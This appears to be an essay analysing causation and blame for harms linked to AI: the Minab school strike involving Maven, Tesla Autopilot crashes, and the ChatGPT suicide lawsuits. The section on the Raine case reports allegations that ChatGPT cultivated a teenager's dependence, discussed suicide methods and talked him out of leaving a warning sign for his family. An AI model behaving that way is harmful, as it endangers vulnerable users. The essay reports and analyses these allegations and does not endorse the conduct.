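The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, across from a naval base. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

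The US military's records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

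The site was probably a "deliberate target", one that planners select well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the process, drawing on accounts from former military officials. CENTCOM keeps a list of such targets, built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

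Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions needed for a strike. Bloomberg's sources said that the school site was among the places Maven recommended attacking on the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. They also said that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

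Claude's role is disputed. Albergotti describes it as a tool within Maven that scans and summarises documents, while The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic denied that Claude had drawn up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that Claude had apparently not been decisive in choosing targets. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled a document about Minab.

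| Link in the chain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | UN finding; CENTCOM's commander has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack |
| The site had visibly become a school | Public satellite images |
| Military records still called it a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials, consistent across several outlets |
| Maven recommended the site | Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's investigation |
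| Staff trusted Maven too much | The same anonymous sources; Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Claude helped choose the target | Disputed |
| Someone carried out the optional check of the underlying intelligence | Unknown |
| A person made the final decision | Pentagon officials describe this as the rule; no account contradicts it |

### How the blame shifted

On 6 March, *This Week in Worcester*, a local news outlet in Massachusetts, published one of the early reports blaming AI. *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* reported that an AI program had flagged the school's position using old, archived intelligence. Defense One (2026) noted that one of the outlet's sources was a Defense Department logistics programmer, who described growing use of a Claude-based system. A logistics programmer would not necessarily know how CENTCOM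 had chosen this target.

Larger newspapers soon pointed to possible human error and outdated data instead. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the school was on a US target list, perhaps because someone had mistaken it for a military site. The New York Times expected the military's inquiry to blame outdated targeting data, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

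On 18 March Albergotti went further and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Analysts had missed small changes in satellite images and public information about the school, including its appearance in Iranian business listings. Software that searched the internet or compared the images might have caught the mistake. In April the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that the Pentagon was at fault in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), which compares Minab with US strikes on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified civilians in 2021.

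Bloomberg's investigation in September again identified AI as one of the causes. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review described three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Some CENTCOM personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it had not done so for Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

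This account conflicts with the March reports less than it seems to, because those reports explained how a school got on the target list, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody removed it. But some outlets reduced the three failures to one. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, although the article lists all three. The French headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* presents Palantir's AI as the cause of the strike, although the article describes overuse of Maven as one of several contributing factors.

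### Removing one link at a time

The outdated record is the clearest but-for cause of the strike on the school. Military experts told Albergotti that CENTCOM would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school. The missiles might still have hit the naval base nearby, but planners would have had no reason to aim at the school.

Whether Maven's recommendation passes the but-for test depends on the baseline. If CENTCOM had planned the first day without Maven, its planners would have had the same target list with the same wrong entry, and they might well have picked the same site. If they would have, the recommendation fails the test.

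Halpern's definition can give a different result. Suppose the planners chose the site because Maven recommended it, and nobody proposed it independently. If we hold that second fact fixed and remove the recommendation, the missiles go elsewhere, so the recommendation is a cause, as the noon order was in the hospital example. If the planners had already chosen the site themselves, the recommendation may have changed nothing and so caused nothing. The public accounts don't show which of these happened.

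Speed is a separate possible cause. Without Maven, CENTCOM might have struck fewer places on the first day, and someone might have looked at Minab again before the strike. Or it might have struck just as many and checked them even less, because the pace came from an order for an extensive assault, not from the software. Maven made that pace easier to reach, but commanders could have used some of the time it saved for checking. An extra hour on each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 analysts working around the clock for one day.

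It is also uncertain whether more time would have helped. A reviewer who searched the internet or opened a recent image could have found the school quickly, but an extra hour spent rereading the same wrong information would have changed nothing. Staff had already had years to correct the record and had not done so. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

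Maven's failure to flag the record is an omission, so the test requires imagining a Maven that did flag it. Such a system seems feasible. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform after the strike. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, point out inconsistencies, and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, though it still cannot correct the official database.

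These changes do not prove that a warning would have saved the school. The new version might have missed this error, and a hurried officer might have approved the target anyway. If so, the omissions were overdetermined, and courts usually find no liability for such omissions. Liability would also depend on whether Palantir had a duty to check the data. Its reply in effect denies that it did, while the staff who expected a warning evidently thought Maven was supposed to check the data.

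Maven could also have contributed through overreliance, even if it processed its data exactly as designed, because people who believe that a system checks for errors may stop checking themselves. Maven is a but-for cause by this route only if, without it, someone would have examined the site properly, recognised the school and got it removed in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step has a probability of 70%, the second 70% given the first, and the third 90% given both. The probability that the school would have survived by this route is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 44%. Although each step is likely, this is below the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court would require.

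The staffing cuts need the same kind of reasoning. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg reported that no such specialist assessed the Minab site. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the Pentagon's abandoned civilian-protection policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the past year. This claim about general causation makes it more plausible that a full team would have caught the Minab error. But a team of ten could not have studied all 1,000 targets closely, and nobody has shown that Minab would have been among those it did study.

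The case against Claude is the weakest. If it handled nothing relevant to Minab, it resembles the loaded gun that nobody fired in Halpern's example. Even if it summarised a document in the file, another model could perhaps have produced the same summary. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has an interest in making the switch sound easy, and a smooth replacement months later is only indirect evidence about February. At most it suggests that Claude made little difference compared with another language model, which is a different baseline from no language model.

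Comparing strikes with and without AI would help, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 US strikes in the Iran campaign. Its use at Minab is therefore weak evidence that it caused the error, since it was used just as much in strikes that hit the right building. Older strikes may be no easier to sort by whether they used AI. A US military spokesperson told Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

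The closest thing to a comparison comes from Somalia, where the US military tested early versions of this technology. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other changes in how the US fought there could also explain the rise, and the Maven of 2026 does far more than those early versions. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that AI makes targeting safer.

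### Why "human error" and "AI error" can both be true

Human mistakes do not rule out the software as a cause of the strike. Analysts failed to update a database, commanders set a fast pace, and reviewers approved a school as a target. Each of these could have contributed, and so could the lack of a warning from Maven. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That describes who had authority over the strike, but the person may still have relied on Maven's recommendation. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

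The phrase "AI error" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Maven malfunctioned, for instance by inventing a target or misreading an image, but the public accounts contain no evidence of that. It could also mean that Maven passed on a false record that a better-designed system would have flagged as doubtful, and the evidence for that is much stronger. People who count only malfunctions as AI error will conclude that humans were to blame, and people who also count design failures can disagree with them while accepting the same facts.

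Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike is compatible with AI having contributed to it. He compares the actual process with one that used more AI, to search public sources and compare images. In the overreliance argument, the comparison is with a process in which staff trusted AI less. The school might have survived under either alternative. CENTCOM's response reflects both ideas, since it expanded the use of Maven for checking and strengthened the procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

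Under the conditions for a superseding cause, a negligent approval would not break the legal link between a flaw in Maven and the deaths, but an intentional or perhaps a reckless one could. The UN mission's war-crime finding matters for Palantir as well as for the military, because a more culpable decision to attack strengthens the argument that responsibility lies with the people who made it and does not extend to Palantir.

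### Three records of one strike

The AI Incident Database (AIID) entry for the strike, *Incident 1492*, is cautiously worded. Its title describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system that was "reportedly implicated". The description mentions possible reliance on outdated target data, and the entry lists both Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated systems.

In August 2026, a month before Bloomberg's investigation, the record consisted of a Washington Post story about the target list and a Guardian article whose headline said that AI had been blamed for the bombing and that there was a more troubling explanation. AIID editors are supposed to determine whether the strike would have happened differently without AI, and on that evidence it was doubtful. Bloomberg's account later gave them a better reason to include the strike, especially under the part of their rule that covers a system's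 omissions.

The language model that applies the MIT classification nevertheless labelled AI as the main cause. The label is hard to reconcile with either source, since one headline was about a mistaken entry on a target list and the other rejected the idea that AI was to blame.

The OECD monitor's first record, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (19 March), contradicted itself. Its headline presented AI as the cause, and its summary named Claude as the system that reportedly made the fatal error. But the severity field read "AI hazard", the category for harm that has not happened yet. The explanation stated that no direct harm had occurred, although the same page put the number of dead at 165 to 180.

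The contradiction comes from the articles grouped under the record. The monitor's language models labelled only one of the six an "incident", the one that discussed the fatal strike. They labelled three others as hazards and two as background information. Those five were about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and related matters, such as AI companies hiring weapons experts. Because "hazard" was the most common label, the whole event became a hazard. The record's explanation matches word for word the one attached to an article about Anthropic's court case.

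By 24 November the monitor had a second record covering the strike, the OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026). It names Maven instead of Claude and classifies the event as an incident. The language model's explanation is that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike on a civilian target, a stronger claim than Bloomberg's sources made five months later.

| Record | Date of this version | AI system named | Causal claim | Category |
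|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | August 2026 | Maven and Claude | Reportedly implicated | Incident |
| MIT label on the AIID record | August 2026 | None | AI is the main cause | Unintentional, after deployment |
| OECD, first record | March 2026 | Claude | AI caused a targeting error | Hazard |
| OECD, second record | November 2026 | Maven | AI directly contributed | Incident |

If both OECD records stand, someone who counts only incidents will count the strike once, and someone who adds incidents and hazards together will count it twice.

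## The Key Largo Autopilot crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

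Autopilot combined a cruise control that adjusted the car's speed with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. It was a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale, so the driver had to watch the road at all times and remained responsible for the car. Unlike the Minab strike, this crash left a detailed public record of what the software did and when.

### The last 66 seconds

Judge Beth Bloom set out much of that record before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode Autopilot's limit but didn't switch the system off, because it stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal only lightly, and McGee never pressed it more than 20% of the way.

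| Time before impact | Distance at a steady 62 mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | 1.1 miles | The display warns that cruise control will not brake while McGee is pressing the accelerator |
| 11 seconds | 1,000 feet | A driver watching the road would by now have a clear view of the intersection |
| 5.8 seconds | 525 feet | The intersection comes within the maximum range that the owner's manual gives for the collision warning |
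| 1.65 seconds | 150 feet | Autopilot shuts itself off and shows a visual alert |

While McGee was feeling for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

### Tesla's argument that the driver alone caused it

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down. He later agreed that nothing had prevented him from stopping. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called him the "sole but-for and proximate cause" of the crash and argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have saved his victims.

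McGee's admissions prove that his inattention was a but-for cause, since an attentive driver would have stopped, but not that it was the only one. To rule out Autopilot as a cause, Tesla also needed to show that McGee would have crashed in the same way without it, or with a better version of it.

The plaintiffs argued that McGee was inattentive partly because of Autopilot. They blamed its name, its weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and Tesla's decision to let people use it on unsuitable roads. The manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee engage it on a two-lane country road with a stop sign at the end.

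Autopilot checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to hold it, the car issued a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car in park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. When he crashed, he had already had one of them on that drive and was one chime away from another. According to Tesla, his hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs answered that this was the problem, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor, and Bloom accepted their argument.

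This history also helped the plaintiffs argue proximate cause, which depends on foreseeability. Tesla's data showed McGee's misuse. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had also recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions and detect inattention better. Tesla did not reply. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's negligence could break the legal link to Tesla only if his reliance on Autopilot had been bizarre.

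### Four ways to change the car

The result of the but-for test depends on which part of the car one changes. The plaintiffs' experts, the accident reconstructionist Alan Moore and the engineer Mary Cummings, proposed several alternatives.

| Change to the car | How it might have prevented the crash | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot will not engage on this road | McGee drives the car himself and pays more attention | Drivers without Autopilot also reach for phones |
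| Three strikeouts disable Autosteer for a week | McGee has probably lost Autosteer by that night | The same |
| A camera watches the driver's eyes | An alarm sounds soon after he looks down | He had ignored many alarms |
| The car reacts to what it detects | It brakes, or warns him in time to brake | Tesla says no 2019 car could have done this |

Showing that either of the first two changes would have prevented the crash takes two steps. It is easy to show that a week-long ban would often have taken Autopilot away from a driver with 23 strikeouts, but much harder to show that he would then have left the phone on the floor. Moore conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Cummings said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would have stayed off his phone without Autopilot.

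McGee's testimony supports both sides. He said he knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. He also said he had expected it to brake for a parked car. He had a reason to want the blame shared, since the victims' side had sued him too. The strikeouts show that he often failed to respond to Autopilot's warnings, but not whether he was more attentive without it, because a strikeout can only happen while Autopilot is on.

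The evidence about the name "Autopilot" is weaker still. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also found the name misleading. This is evidence that the name can mislead people (general causation). As for whether it misled McGee (specific causation), he said he knew the car could not drive itself, and there was no evidence that he had seen the Tesla commercial in which a caption said the driver was "only there for legal reasons".

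The fourth change would have worked most directly, since the car had already detected the Tahoe. The two sides chose different baselines. Moore compared the car with one that acted on what it had detected. Tesla compared it with its competitors, and its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year. Bloom excluded the expert's daytime tests at 25 mph as too unlike the crash, but admitted the night-time tests at about 60 mph.

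Florida law favours Tesla's kind of comparison, because jurors must judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. The plaintiffs could meet that standard for road restrictions, since General Motors already limited Super Cruise to suitable roads, but it was harder to meet for automatic braking. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that a car that braked for hazards outside its lane might also brake for imaginary ones and cause other crashes. That is a reasonable objection to the design, but it is irrelevant to whether such braking would have saved Benavides.

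Bloom let the case go to trial. She required evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries, and accepted that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road. She thought a jury could find from the experts' evidence that a better system would probably have made him more attentive. She also rejected the idea that a crash has only one proximate cause.

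### How a jury divides fault 33 to 67

If both McGee's inattention and a defect in Autopilot were necessary for the crash, removing either would have prevented all of the harm, so in that sense each caused 100% of it. The jury's percentages instead measure how much each party was at fault compared with the other. Other methods of dividing responsibility for a harm use probabilities or averages, but juries have no formula, and this one did not have to explain its figures.

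The 33% is also not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. Before dividing the fault, jurors had to find it more likely than not that a defect was a cause. If they had thought that probability was only a third, Tesla would have owed nothing.

Under Florida's comparative fault rules, each party generally pays only for its own share, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's 67%. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. In states that still apply joint and several liability, under which each wrongdoer can owe the full amount, Tesla might have had to pay for all of the harm.

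The same percentages would have had a very different effect if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing. The outcomes could differ this way even if the car's design and its part in the crash were identical.

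### Why the $200 million was not divided

| | Jury's total | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | 33% = $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | 33% = $23.10 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | 33% = $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | 100% = $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

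Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists early stories about a $329 million verdict, which is the total award, while later reports give $243 million, the amount Tesla owes. Compensation covers the victims' losses, which Tesla and McGee both caused, so the court splits it. Punitive damages punish Tesla's own conduct, and the jury set that amount for Tesla alone. If the court had applied Tesla's 33% share of the fault to the whole $329 million, Tesla would have owed about $109 million.

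McGee's share could still reduce the punitive damages indirectly. Florida caps punitive damages in many cases at three times compensation. Based on the full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million, well above the award. Based on Tesla's $42.57 million share, it would be about $128 million, which would cut the award by $72 million. Tesla argues for the lower cap, saying the higher one would punish it for harm the jury attributed to McGee. It also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the $42.57 million it owes in compensation, and that Florida law allows none in this case.

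The jury may have awarded part of the punitive damages for conduct that did not cause the crash. The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla had concealed the car's data in the months after the crash, which cannot have caused it. Cummings, on a Bloomberg podcast whose transcript Tesla attached to its motion, thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of the alleged concealment. Bloom had ruled that the evidence of concealment was irrelevant to punitive damages, according to Tesla, but let the plaintiffs use it to argue that Tesla knew its system was defective.

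### The 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). On 20 February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Bloom held that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

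Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* notes that Bloom had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

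The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that campaigns for free enterprise, wants the appeals court to rule out punitive damages whenever someone else bears most of the fault. Under that rule, Tesla would owe no punitive damages if the jury put 51% of the fault on McGee but could owe hundreds of millions of dollars if it put 49% on him, even though jurors have no precise way to tell the two apart.

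Tesla also relies on a February 2025 ruling in a Florida state appeal over the death of another driver, Jeremy Banner. Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote that Banner's estate had not shown the level of negligence needed to claim punitive damages. The ruling did not decide whether Autopilot had caused Banner's death.

### The trials Tesla won

Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California, both in 2023. In Los Angeles, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb on a city street and its airbag injured her face. The jury awarded her nothing. The Riverside County case concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died and his two passengers were badly hurt. Tesla pointed out that Lee had been drinking and said it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. The jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing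 defect.

The Key Largo plaintiffs probably won more because of their theory of the case than because the victims were innocent, since Lee's passengers were also innocent and lost their suit. The Riverside jury had to decide whether Lee's car had left the factory with a fault that made it veer off the road. Once the jurors decided it had not, they did not need to consider how much of the crash to attribute to Autopilot. The Key Largo plaintiffs, by contrast, could accept that Autosteer had worked as designed and argue that the design encouraged drivers to look away.

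### How investigators explained the Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. The safety operator, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at a phone.

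As in Key Largo, a distracted person was supervising a system that detected the danger but did not respond in time. The NTSB, which does not divide fault into percentages, named one probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road, and two groups of contributing factors. The first group was Uber's poor assessment of risks, poor oversight of its operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The second was Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

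The NTSB did not list the software's failure to recognise Herzberg, although the report describes it at length. She would have survived if the car had classified her correctly and braked, so the failure passes the but-for test. The omission makes sense because the NTSB's purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the operator and Uber's procedures were there to catch the mistakes expected of test software. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so nobody has to use its list to divide up liability.

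Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### How people divide blame between drivers and machines

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a pattern that fits the Tempe prosecution. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle an emergency they had little practice with.

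Experiments suggest that ordinary people do some of this shifting themselves. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to intervene, and each could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

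Awad and colleagues concluded that juries may be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars. In Key Largo, the kind of case they had in mind, McGee looked away, the car failed to react, and the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee. But he was also speeding, so that share could be fair, and the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla is hard to call lenient. One verdict cannot show whether jurors would have blamed a human co-driver more than they blamed Tesla.

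The experimental evidence is also mixed. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a person did. The two results are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it fails alone but less harshly when they can also blame a careless driver.

### How crash statistics attribute

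Regulators need rules they can apply to hundreds of crashes without holding a trial for each. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance or self-driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In June 2025 the agency kept the 30-second window but stopped requiring reports of some less serious driver-assistance crashes, such as those that had been reportable only because a vehicle needed towing.

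Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash, so the 30-second window includes the crash, while a rule that counted only systems engaged at the moment of impact would have missed it. Tesla's own safety statistics use a five-second window, which would also include it. But neither rule involves the counterfactual question of whether the crash would have happened without Autopilot. If a lorry hits a Tesla from behind while it is waiting at a red light with Autopilot on, the crash meets the 30-second condition even though Autopilot had nothing to do with it.

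A crash in Texas shows how little the 30-second window can establish about Autopilot's role. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If Autopilot had been on within the previous 30 seconds, this crash would meet the same condition as McGee's, even though McGee had pressed the pedal more lightly and his car was still steering itself.

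NHTSA looked more closely at individual crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. It began with 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, and set aside 489 of them. In those, there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation for some other reason. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

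| Type of crash | Number | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 | 45% |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 | 31% |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident, for example by turning the wheel | 111 | 24% |

About half of the allegations remained after review, but that does not show that Autopilot caused those 467 crashes. For the largest group, 211 crashes, investigators considered whether an attentive driver could have avoided or softened the collision. That comparison changes the driver and keeps Autopilot, so it shows that inattention mattered but not what caused it. Some of those drivers would presumably have been distracted in any car.

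NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design gave drivers too much confidence and did too little to keep them attentive. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. The Key Largo jury accepted a similar theory. Tesla responded to NHTSA with a recall in December 2023 that strengthened the warnings but did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes in cars that had already received the changes.

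Measuring how many crashes Autopilot causes or prevents would require crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with and without it. Those rates can't be calculated from the crash counts collected under the reporting order, because the data don't include the miles driven with each system. Tesla's published per-mile comparison appears to show that cars crash far less often on Autopilot. However, people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the difference could be largely due to the type of road.

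## Lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that August. Their case is now part of a coordinated group of lawsuits in a San Francisco court, and the group had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

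In most of the ChatGPT cases, the harm came about through the victim's own decision, which makes causation harder to prove than in the Key Largo crash, where the two people hit had no control over the car. Nobody can be sure what a person in distress would have done after a different conversation. Even if the conversation was a factual cause, a court may treat the suicide as a superseding cause that breaks the legal link to OpenAI.

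### The parents' account

Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* describes a gradual change in Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. He began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and the deaths of his dog and grandmother. ChatGPT responded with sympathy and more questions, and presented itself as a friend who knew him better than his brother did. From January 2025 it discussed methods of suicide with him, and in their last conversation, hours before he died, it answered practical questions about his plan.

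One exchange is especially important for causation. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to.

Adam Raine's parents blame OpenAI's design choices, including changes to ChatGPT's instructions. In 2022 ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and never to leave the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. His parents say that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that ten times as many of his messages contained self-harm language.

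Those figures fit the parents' account but are weak evidence that the February change caused the increase. A teenager whose condition is getting worse may write more often, and more about self-harm, regardless of the chatbot's instructions. The effect of the May 2024 change is even harder to test, because Adam started using ChatGPT four months after it, so he had no chats under the earlier, stricter rule to compare with his later ones.

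Fortune (2025) also reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. This comparison is weak evidence against ChatGPT, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems flagged for self-harm are more telling. Like McGee's 23 strikeouts in the Tesla case, they suggest that the company had the information it needed to foresee the harm, although they do not show that acting on it would have prevented the death.

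### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the filing, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also said that the chatbot directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it he had repeatedly reached out to people in the weeks and days before he died.

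OpenAI also blames misuse. According to Gizmodo, the company's rules required Adam to have parental permission, banned the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argues that Adam's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part".

Whether misuse caused the whole harm or only part of it makes a large difference to the damages. California reduces a family's damages by the share of fault that the jury assigns to the person who died, so misuse that caused part of the harm would lower the award without eliminating it. Misuse is generally a complete defence in a product case only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be difficult for OpenAI to argue, because it wrote a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm in the expectation that some people would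 try.

The earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger argument, since they raise the possibility that Adam would have died anyway. The more than 100 suggestions to seek help are harder to assess. They did not save him, so another hundred might not have either, but they also show that ChatGPT kept responding to signs of danger by continuing the conversation. The two sides also disagree about what the chats contain. Raine and Raine say that ChatGPT never redirected Adam elsewhere while it was becoming his confidant.

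### Which part of ChatGPT to remove

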